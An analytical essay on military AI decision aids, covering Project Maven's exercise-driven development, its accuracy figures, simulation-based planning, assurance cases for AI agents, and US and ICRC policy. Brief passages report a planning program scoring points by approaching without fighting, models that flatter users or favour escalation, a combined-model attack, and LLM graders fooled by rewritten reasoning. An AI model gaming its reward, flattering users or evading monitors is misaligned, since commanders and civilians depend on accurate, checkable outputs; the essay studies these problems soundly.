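The best-documented example of improvement through use comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors about that development, and her team watched one of the exercises.

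OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test at a base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that this first test did not go especially well.

The corps then worked in 90-day cycles. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, and the developers had to have something ready for the next exercise. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Sometimes the programme gave two firms the same task and compared their results. Engineers from the firms sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and noted what frustrated them.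 When soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

These exercises provide feedback that is hard to get in war. The organisers placed the targets and know what each one is, so they can identify a wrong label the same afternoon. The developer responsible for the error may be in the room and can try again within 90 days.

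An exercise can't prepare the software for everything, though. When the corps went to Europe in February 2022 to help Ukraine, the models were poorly adapted to snow and tanks. According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Americans gathered new satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the models overnight. By May the corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on one day, according to Kraus. Advocates can fairly cite this as evidence that use improves an aid faster than any laboratory would. But many of the targets were military vehicles, which an analyst can often recognise in a later picture, and later pictures help far less with strikes on houses.

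People can also check warnings quickly when attacks are frequent. *Raven Sentry* describes an aid that used news reports, social media, imagery and environmental data to predict which areas of Afghanistan were at risk of insurgent attack. The aid's users could learn within days whether an attack had happened, at least where nobody had sent troops who might have deterred it.

### What the twenty people matched

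Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* dates the result to 2022, and CSIS connects it with exercises in 2023 and 2024.

The comparison was about efficiency. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets, which freed the developers from preset technical milestones. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET said the corps could pass a target digitally from one system to another in under a minute. Army leaders hoped eventually to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 would then have to make one decision every 3.6 seconds, which would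 give each person 72 seconds per decision if each decision needed only one person.

Neither Probasco nor CSIS gives the share of targets that were correct. This omission is serious, because a cell could work even faster by approving every suggestion without looking. It is also odd, because the organisers of an exercise know what the targets are and could easily have counted the errors. The corps may well have counted them and kept the figures secret.

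The two cells also worked under different conditions, because the staff of 2003 was fighting a war and the corps was running an exercise. Satellites, networks and ordinary software had improved in the meantime, so even a fair comparison of the two cells would not isolate the contribution of AI. Scarlet Dragon would be a good place to run a better test, which would give similar teams the same imagery, containing known targets, and let a randomly chosen half use Maven. The organisers could then count correct targets, false alarms and misses as well as measuring the time taken.

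The saving in labour is nevertheless so large that it is probably real. Cukor has said that analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that gathers the data for them could leave more time to check each target. Commanders could also use that time to process more targets, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that they wanted higher output.

### How accurate the labels are

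The best-known figures for recognition accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, according to Military Times. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Its training pictures came disproportionately from deserts, which may explain some of its trouble elsewhere. The published comparison does not include a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot work out from it how many of Maven's flags were right.

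The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison, though it has said more about volume. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that, according to the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven, computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated language models and 5,000 afterwards. The agency has also created formal criteria for evaluating models and accredited two, but MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* does not report how accurate they were.

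The models have probably improved since 2024. In their first deployment, in Somalia in 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong. That figure can't be compared with the later 60%, because it is a share of the software's flags, while the 60% seems to be a share of the objects shown to the software. People who argue that aids improve through use have particular reason to want the same measure published every year, since it would be the most direct evidence for their view.

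Even the figures of 2024 don't show that Maven made the corps worse at finding targets. If a day's imagery contains 100 launchers and the analysts have time for only a tenth of it, then working alone they see ten launchers and recognise about eight. If Maven scans everything and flags 60 launchers, and the analysts confirm 84% of those, they find about 50. A program that is worse than an analyst at judging any single picture can therefore help the analysts find many more launchers. But the advantage shrinks if Maven also flags thousands of lorries, because the analysts then spend their day rejecting them or start to accept them. "Accept. Accept. Accept," one officer told Manson, describing how he agreed with the software's conclusions in rapid succession.

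An Air Force experiment shows why checking matters for the software too. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, and he attributed the errors to the wrong training data. Advocates could rightly say that early trials reveal such faults and engineers can fix them, but the Air Force found this one because somebody compared the program's labels with the facts. If analysts accept every label and engineers treat acceptance as proof that the label was correct, more use will make the program look better without making it more accurate.

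### Testing plans in a simulator

Courses of action are harder to test in an exercise, because a unit can carry out only one plan at a time. Staffs therefore compare plans in wargames and simulations. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe the usual sequence. The staff works out what the mission requires, drafts several plans, tests each against the enemy's expected moves, and recommends one. Park, Shim and Kim warn that a plan may fail if the staff has misjudged what the enemy will do. They also note that few public evaluations exist of systems that automate the whole sequence.

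AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, would bring simulation to the leaders of small units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes two ways to use it. In the first, the leader draws a route on the digital map that many units already carry. The system then copies the soldiers, the route and the suspected enemy into a three-dimensional simulation and plays the plan back. In the second, the software looks for a better plan by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually favours the actions that earned more.

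Corbett tested both in a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California, with about ten soldiers on each side. He used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and allowed six hours, roughly the time a small unit has for planning. The playback worked for a single squad on a simple route. The search for plans finished within six hours but failed. In the main trial, the points levelled off after nearly four hours of training, and the squad had never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then tried four variants of the training, but none reached the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors he had set as the threshold for success.

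The scoring rules may help to explain this. Killing the whole enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier, or about 9.5 in total. But moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points at each decision, and a run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad might collect up to 10 points by approaching without fighting. The three highest-scoring versions, with scores between 7.75 and 8.66, recorded no enemy killed and no friendly losses. The only version that recorded any kills scored 2.04, although its rules awarded fewer kinds of points. Corbett attributes the result to the program settling too early on mediocre routes, and the two explanations are compatible. He hopes to start the search from the leader's own plan, which should at least be better than random movement, but he has not yet tested this.

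Playback has a different limitation. Corbett's simulated soldiers can't take cover inside buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery or mortar fire, and they move only in preset formations. As a result, a plan that relies on the shelter of a stone house will look worse than it is, and one that crosses a field within range of enemy mortars will look safe. The tool can still give useful estimates of how long the march will take and at what distance the squads will meet, but its casualty forecasts deserve much less trust.

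Running a simulation more times does not correct for what it leaves out. Suppose a plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs, none of which include enemy mortars. The statistical error on that 90% is only about one percentage point. But if half of the real enemy units have mortars, and the plan works 30% of the time against those, its true chance of success is 60%. A million runs would still give about 90%, with an even smaller statistical error. Simulated runs show what follows from the simulator's rules, and somebody has to check those rules against evidence from outside it.

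Advocates can correctly reply that a leader who plans without a simulator relies on a mental model of the battle, which also leaves things out. One could test whether the simulator helps by having leaders plan real field exercises with and without it and comparing how often their plans succeed. Corbett plans a study with real users, but it would examine how much time and mental effort the tool requires of leaders. He also proposes to estimate casualties in the simulator itself, so the estimates would have the same omissions.

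### Decisions on whether to go to war

Some people extend the argument to the decision to go to war. Political leaders considering war ask senior commanders what is possible and what would follow, and the commanders answer partly by intuition. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they made key planning decisions by professional judgment, discretion and intuition. Intuition can be excellent, as when a radiologist recognises a disease at a glance because she has seen thousands of X-rays and learned which of her diagnoses were right. But a general may advise on starting a war only once in his career, so he has little chance to learn from his errors.

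A decision aid might help in modest ways. It could list options that the staff has overlooked, point out when a briefing contains only evidence for its author's preferred plan, or let commanders practise on simulated crises where failure harms nobody. It might also prompt leaders to consider an enemy's will to fight, which Manson says Russia failed to assess sufficiently before invading Ukraine. She says the US military is beginning to try out AI systems to assess whether a plan will work, but warns that such systems tend to agree with the user and that several studies found that they tend to favour escalation.

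Unaided people certainly have a poor record in decisions about major wars. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Churchill's disaster at Gallipoli. But that record does not show that an aid would do better, and the argument that aids improve through use is weakest for these decisions. Maven's developers had a new exercise every few months, while a government may consider a major war once in a decade. Simulated crises would provide more practice, but a commander could become very good at the simulation without getting any better at judging a real opponent. More modest uses, such as finding options or evidence that a staff has missed, are easier to defend because the staff can check whether the aid found any.

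### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Critics of the second view worry that a staff can steadily improve a number that has little to do with success. Their standard example is the Hamlet Evaluation System, used in the Vietnam War. Nobody could directly observe whether the South Vietnamese government was winning over the countryside, so from 1967 American advisers graded each of more than 12,000 hamlets every month, from A to E, on eighteen indicators of security and development. Computers turned the grades into maps and a headline figure, the share of the population living in "relatively secure" places.

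An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets, more than he could visit properly in a month, and he knew that his superiors wanted progress. In January 1968 officials put the relatively secure share at about two thirds. Late that month the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, attacking towns and cities across the country. The grades may have been fairly accurate about daily life in the hamlets, since the offensive fell mainly on the towns. But officials had wrongly treated the headline figure as a measure of how the war was going.

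Maven's public figures can lead to the same mistake. Targets per day are easy to count, but it is much harder to know whether striking them advances a government's aims. Bateman, a former Pentagon official, made this point in his interview with Manson, recalling that the Pentagon had treated body counts as a sign of winning in past wars. The danger increases when developers improve the software every 90 days, because they will improve whatever their commander measures. If he measures efficiency, they may deliver a faster system without anyone learning whether its targets are better.

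Defenders of measurement reply that people can audit a flawed measure but not an unrecorded judgment. The Hamlet system supports them, because the advisers' reports were on file and researchers could study their reliability during the war. In 1970 the Americans replaced the advisers' letter grades with answers to factual questions that a computer combined, so an adviser could no longer simply award the grade he wanted.

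Decades later the files made a much more ambitious audit possible. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin noticed that the computer had calculated a fine-grained score for each hamlet and then rounded it to a whole number. Planners saw only the rounded number and used it to decide where to bomb. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost alike, but one appeared as a 2 and the other as a 3, and the less secure rating made bombing more likely. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of such thresholds and estimated that the bombing increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government. They could not have made this comparison if commanders had picked the hamlets by unrecorded intuition.

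This is a strong reply, but it came half a century too late to help the people in the hamlets. To correct an aid while it is in use, an auditor needs access to the records and a reason to look for errors. Maven can store damage assessments in the same system as the targets, so much of the material for an audit may already be in one place. But outsiders can't examine it, because the project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years.

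## The view that use should stay within what tests can support

People who hold the third view would let officers rely on software to spot a rocket launcher in a lorry, because a patrol can find out whether the launcher was there. They would not let officers rely on it to read a rival's intentions, because nobody can find out whether the rival would have backed down under a different plan. They argue that an officer has no good reason to trust an answer nobody can check, whether or not the software is usually right, and that misplaced trust can lead to a bad strike that kills civilians who had no part in the decision.

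Some people combine this view with support for early use. Emelia Probasco, who studied Maven's development and recommended putting AI tools into working command centres, also led the writing of an early case for limits. The two positions are compatible when the tools have narrow jobs, but they conflict when evidence is missing, because someone who trusts improvement through use would keep a tool running until a fault appears, while someone who wants limits would keep it away from a task until it has been shown to work.

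### What data about war can support

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask how clear a tool's job is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its operators understand its output. The question about data restricts use the most, because records of combat are scarce. Even meteorologists, who have enormous records of the weather, can forecast it reliably only about a week ahead. Planners had this problem before AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

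Training data may also fail to match new conditions, as when Maven's models met snow in 2022, and in war the opponent makes this worse on purpose. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways that the other does not expect. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war.)

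Probasco and colleagues also worried about early demonstrations of language models as all-purpose assistants. A single program would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Testers may have checked only some of these tasks, but the operator types every request into the same box and gets every answer in the same fluent prose. Probasco and colleagues therefore expect operators to use such tools in ways nobody has tested.

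This was written in 2024, before AI forecasters matched the best human forecasters in contests on public questions, and its scepticism about predicting human behaviour is now too broad. That scepticism still applies to forecasts that rely on secret and possibly planted reports, which those contests did not cover.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Testers can build an assurance case to justify trust in a system. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptable for some use, evidence about how the system behaves, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

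Suppose an army claims that a program will find nine in ten rocket launchers in a certain province, and its evidence is a test in which the program found 900 of 1,000 launchers in labelled pictures. The army also has to explain why the province will resemble the test. The pictures should come from the same type of camera and the same season, and the enemy's crews should be no better at hiding launchers than the crews in the pictures. If the test used desert pictures and the province is under snow, the test result is still accurate and the claim may be true, but the result is no longer a good reason to believe it.

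Richard and colleagues think that AI agents fail mainly at this third part. An army can run every required test and still have little reason to believe that an agent will behave in the headquarters as it did in the test. To find out why, they reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 testing practices and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

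| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It works out new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| | They know its inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| | They know every tool and database it connects to | Its set of tools and helper agents can grow after approval |
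| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without any declared change |
| | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Combining parts | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents send one another free text that no tester wrote |
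| Supervision | An operator can understand it and intervene in time | It works fast, changes over time and delegates tasks |

Testers sort behaviour into classes so that they don't have to test every case. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes two moves. One would send a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other would move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class may check the harmless move and miss the disastrous one.

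Long tasks cause a different problem. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each right 98% of the time, it gets all 20 right about 67% of the time if the steps fail independently. They usually don't, because a mistake at step three changes what the agent sees at step four. Testers therefore can't calculate how reliably the agent completes the whole task from how reliably it completes each step, and have to run the whole task many times.

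Parts that pass their own tests can also fail together. One agent may plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, all competently but with different assumptions about where the same troops are. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two language models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents in a headquarters would fail, but it does show that good results for each part are not enough.

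### A map of ships over two watches

One of their scenarios illustrates the problems with sources and memory. A group of warships shares a map of the vessels around it. An agent maintains the map from ships' radar, patrol aircraft, submarines' listening equipment and allied reports. When it estimates that part of the map is out of date, it chooses which of these sources to query. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the map.

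Suppose testers want to know whether storms make the map worse, and they find that the agent misplaces 5% of vessels in calm weather and 15% in storms. If the agent always used the same sensors, they could blame the weather. But during the storms, the agent relied less on radar and more on allied reports, some of them hours old. The extra errors may come from the storm or from the agent's choice of sources. The navy would need better radar to fix the first problem and a rule about old reports to fix the second. The testers could repeat the trial and force the agent to use the same sources in all weather, but then they would be testing a system that the navy does not intend to use.

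The agent also determines where the map has gaps. If it misses a stretch of water that no sensor has covered, it won't send one there, and the map will show the officer empty sea.

Suppose that at two in the morning the radar picks up a slow vessel, and the agent infers that it is a fishing boat. At four a new officer takes over and sees a fishing boat on the map. The agent has passed on its inferences and observations without marking which is which, so the officer may assume that somebody saw fishing nets. When the vessel turns towards the warships at five, the officer and the agent may both treat it as a fishing boat behaving oddly, when they should be checking whether it is a fishing boat at all.

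Nobody has changed the software since the test, so a rule that requires new tests after a declared change doesn't apply. The navy could wipe the agent's memory at every change of watch, which would restore the system the testers approved. But it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted the agent for.

### Claims that tests could still support

Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims about agents if the methods mature, and the map shows what those claims might look like.

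The navy could give the agent a limited role, such as keeping the map in named waters from a listed set of sensors, with no part in recommending fire. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for, then test it on samples of those conditions. The method will transfer imperfectly, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

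Testers could judge the agent's steps as well as its final map. An agent that ignored a warning from an aircraft and got the right answer by luck should fail the test. Reading thousands of steps is slow, so developers increasingly use a second language model to grade them, but this is risky. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the graders' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to choose which runs people should review, but not to certify a system.

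Developers can build some limits into the software itself. For example, a separate program could stop the agent from relabelling a vessel as hostile unless two sensors agree. Testers can check that this block works without predicting everything else the agent might do. The approach suits exact rules, but nobody can write one for understanding what an enemy captain wants.

Finally, testers could measure how much the agent's answers vary. They could replay one recorded night 100 times, starting the agent with the same memory each time, and count how often it gives each label. If the agent labels the slow vessel a fishing boat in 60 runs and a patrol boat in 40, the officer should know that before acting on either label.

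The evidence for this view is mostly reasoning. Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents work and from the assumptions behind the tests, and they ran no tests themselves. They read public documents, so secret programmes may already do better, and many of the remedies come from recent papers and have not been tried in a military headquarters. They also left the fourth group, supervision, largely for later work, although governments rely on it most when they promise that a human will stay in charge. Their review therefore supports the conclusion that public evidence does not justify broad trust in agents, but it does not show that any particular agent is unreliable. A government that disagrees could publish an assurance case.

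### How little published testing concerns statecraft

The public record is even thinner for decisions about crises and war. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, looked for evaluations of AI in statecraft, which includes diplomacy, sanctions, crisis response and the use of force. They screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, from research on AI and related fields published between 2018 and April 2026, and found twelve evaluations. Seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, and five dealt with real-world statecraft directly. One of the five, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, offers advice and a framework but no experiment.

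The count of twelve papers is more informative than their 0.015% share of the total, which means little because most AI researchers have no reason to write about foreign policy. The count is probably too low, though. The survey's bibliography lists a benchmark of language models on critical foreign policy decisions that is not among the five, and governments may have run tests that they keep secret. Even if the true number of public studies were several times higher, it would be a small basis for trusting software with advice on a blockade.

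Pozniak and Sania propose breaking the work into tasks that people can check, such as listing the parties and their constraints, spotting signs of escalation, and drawing up options. Experts could judge a list of options by asking whether each one is legal, whether the list includes ways to calm the crisis, and whether it presents the trade-offs honestly. They could do this without knowing how the rejected options would have turned out. Pozniak and Sania would also compare people alone, the software alone, and the two together.

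This is sensible, but comparing it with the work of Richard and colleagues shows a drawback. An official who receives a tested list of constraints, a tested warning and a tested list of options must still combine them into a decision. The tests cover only the pieces, which may rest on conflicting assumptions. Pozniak and Sania deliberately leave the combining to people because they want an accountable person to make the contestable judgments. Their proposal can therefore make the advice more trustworthy, but we would still know little about whether the final decisions improve.

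### Approval that expires

If an agent can drift after testers approve it, the approval shouldn't be permanent. Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person or office responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

The navy could keep a copy of the ship-mapping agent exactly as the testers approved it, with its original memory. It would feed the same sample of live readings to the copy and to the agent in service, and compare their maps. Approval would lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the maps differed by more than a set amount. A named officer would sign to accept the risk from questions that no test had answered, such as what the agent does when an enemy plants false allied reports. Without a signature, the developer, the testers and the commander may each assume that someone else dealt with the risk.

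It is hard to choose how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the frozen copy's before the agent is retested. The agent has a memory so that its behaviour can change, and some of the differences will be improvements. Richard and colleagues consider this problem unresolved.

Frequent updates also cause trouble. A strict rule would have ended the approval of every Maven function that depended on Claude when the Pentagon replaced it in 2026. American medical regulators offer one compromise. They let the maker of a device describe a limited range of future changes and then make them without a new application. Under such a plan, a developer working in 90-day cycles could keep updating a system as long as the changes stayed within that range.

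A system can also need a new review because people have learned of a fault in it, even if the system itself has not changed. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, invents a case in which officers choose targets with the help of a language model that did well in tests. Under pressure, the officers phrase their requests urgently, and the model then prioritises speed over accuracy. A month later, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The model already had this fault when it passed its tests, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not have applied.

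Kwik, a legal researcher, therefore wants reviews to be provisional, to continue after a system enters service, and to draw on data that the armed forces actively collect. In his example, the commander should suspend the model at once. Even if engineers soon discover the cause, Kwik thinks it would be prudent to retire the model and test it extensively, since a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation. He accepts that current law probably does not require such reviews and that they would burden poorer states. The reviews are meant to prevent a mistake from being repeated, and would come too late for its first victims.

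In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC also calls for protections at the moment of decision. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge an aid's output, check it against another source, and have time to think. The second source has to be independent, because an officer who checks the aid's label against an intelligence report the aid has already used is only reading the same evidence again. The ICRC urges particular caution with tools that recommend actions or make predictions, and considers an officer unlikely to meet his legal obligations if he relies on a single aid's output to decide whether a target is lawful. It also wants states to legally review aids that affect how forces use weapons. The ICRC's 2025 submission contained 16 preliminary recommendations on decision aids, according to its *AI in Military Decision Making*.

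The ICRC accepts that the aids could reduce civilian harm, for instance by estimating civilian casualties before a strike or by alerting troops to civilians and protected emblems. It is not asking armies to give up the aids.

### American rules and the people who enforce them

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It has the kind of review clause that advocates of limits want. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures expected against it take it outside what reviewers approved.

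The directive does not cover decision aids, though. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not to software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact because a person still gives the order. In their view, the software has already shaped the choice by the time that person sees it. International talks have the same gap. The Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, points out in a submission to the UN that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons deals only with those weapons.

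Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision aids. They want one accountable individual for each attack that involves AI targeting, legal review of the aids, records of the models' written reasoning, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets at a single stage would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 officers. Advocates of faster targeting would call this unworkable, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways could reply that a force should not strike more targets than its officers can review.

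Since the 2023 revision, Congress has directed a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, under section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. The framework could supply better evidence, but it would not by itself bring decision aids under the directive's review rules.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The armed services run most of their own tests, and the office oversees them and reports to Congress on whether systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more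 than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties. Half the staff could perform them if much of the old work was redundant, but assessing agents repeatedly would add a good deal of new work.

### The cost of waiting

Critics reply that limits leave decisions to unaided people, who also make grave mistakes. This is a fair objection to a ban, but it has less force against limits on particular tasks, because testers can check much of what Maven does well, such as searching imagery and keeping everyone on one database. Advocates of limits can add that staffs using the same model may all make the same mistake at the same time, while staffs working on their own will probably make different ones. Pozniak and Sania raise this concern about ministries and allies that depend on the same few models.

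Keeping use within what tests can support can still cause mistakes that an aid would have prevented, because an untested aid may be better than the staff it would help. A strict version of the view would also rule out some of the evidence it requires, since Richard and colleagues find that some evidence about agents can come only from use. They favour fielding in stages, with monitoring at each stage, which is fairly close to the practice in Scarlet Dragon, where engineers sat beside the soldiers.

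Critics also argue that rivals won't wait. Probasco and colleagues collected official statements that support this argument. The Chinese military has asked for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions, and an Australian study predicted that adversaries who adopt such technology would decide much faster. But a rival gains from speed only if its fast decisions are good enough. A Russian statement in the same collection presents "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" as a future benefit, and an army that believed its software did this would endanger itself as well as others.

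How much harm comes from waiting for better tests depends on the task. When a missile is in the air, officers have minutes or less, but testers can check a tracking program against practice launches, so the limits allow the aid where speed matters most. When a government is choosing between a blockade and talks, tests can support very little use of an aid, but the government often has days to decide and loses less by working without one. The hard cases lie between these, where the decision is urgent and the facts are difficult to check even afterwards, as when a suspected commander may leave a house within the hour. The staff risk killing a family if they rely on an unproven aid and letting a real commander escape if they don't. To compare those risks, they would need to know how often the aid is right about people in houses, which they cannot learn from tests on launchers and tanks.

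## Whether a good record on common events supports trust in rare ones

An army can test an aid on thousands of lorries and launchers, but its government may need the aid most on the day another state attacks, which may come once in a generation or never. People who want to field aids early tend to see a long run of good results as a reason to trust them on that day too. People who want limits reply that those results show only how well the aid works on ordinary days. Part of this disagreement is about arithmetic, and on that part the people who want limits are mostly right.

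### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000. If one check in 100,000 coincides with a real attack, then ten million checks include 100 attacks. The system raises an alarm for 99 of them, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms therefore correspond to real attacks, although the system is correct on 99.9% of checks.

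Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system in 1980, after a computer fault had twice sent bomber crews to their aircraft. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 147 conferences in eighteen months at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. None of the threats was an attack. The system's satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Engineers could make the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then miss a launch.

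A second sensor helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. The American system checked the satellites against radars, which track the missile itself. If a radar with the same error rates checks every alarm in the example, it confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm from both sensors is right about 91% of the time. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that also produces a false alarm on the radar, the radar confirms about 1,000 false alarms, and an alarm from both is right only 9% of the time. The value of the second sensor depends heavily on how often the two fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each fails alone.

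The chance that an alarm is right depends just as heavily on the base rate. If a crisis makes attack 100 times more likely, so that it coincides with one check in 1,000, even a single alarm is right about half the time. No sensor measures how likely an attack is, so officers have to judge it from politics, and they may judge it badly. In 1983, for example, the Soviet intelligence programme RYaN was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and anyone who expected one had more reason to believe an alarm.

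### How many clean trials it takes

After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that an aid's failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the aid fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

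To show that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the aid fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total. A headquarters that ran one full exercise a week would take 58 years to complete 3,000, and its software would change many times before then.

The rule also limits what officers can learn from false alarms. After 147 false alarms in a row, officers can be confident only that fewer than about 2% of such alarms are real. Concluding that the alarms are always false would go well beyond the evidence.

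The longest record, roughly eighty years without nuclear war, is only weak evidence that deterrence and its safeguards work, though people sometimes take it as proof. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%, the chance of eighty years without one is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about two thirds. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war for the record to be twenty times as likely under the lower estimate.

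Even this calculation overstates how much we can learn from the record, because it assumes the risk was the same every year. The risk in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, was surely different from the risk in 1995, and we may learn little about the weapons and warning systems of 2026 from those of the 1950s.

### Software that almost never fails

Aircraft engineers faced this problem once software began to control planes. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could demonstrate such reliability. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t).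 A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

A tester may have other reasons for confidence, such as experience with similar programs. But Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all of her confidence would have to come from those reasons. In one of their examples, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours without it failing can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if she more or less believed that before the test.

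Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers made repairs after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, so those that remain are rare. Maven's developers, who worked in 90-day cycles, could probably remove a fault that showed up in every exercise, but they would have little chance of finding one that showed up in one exercise in 1,000.

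Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

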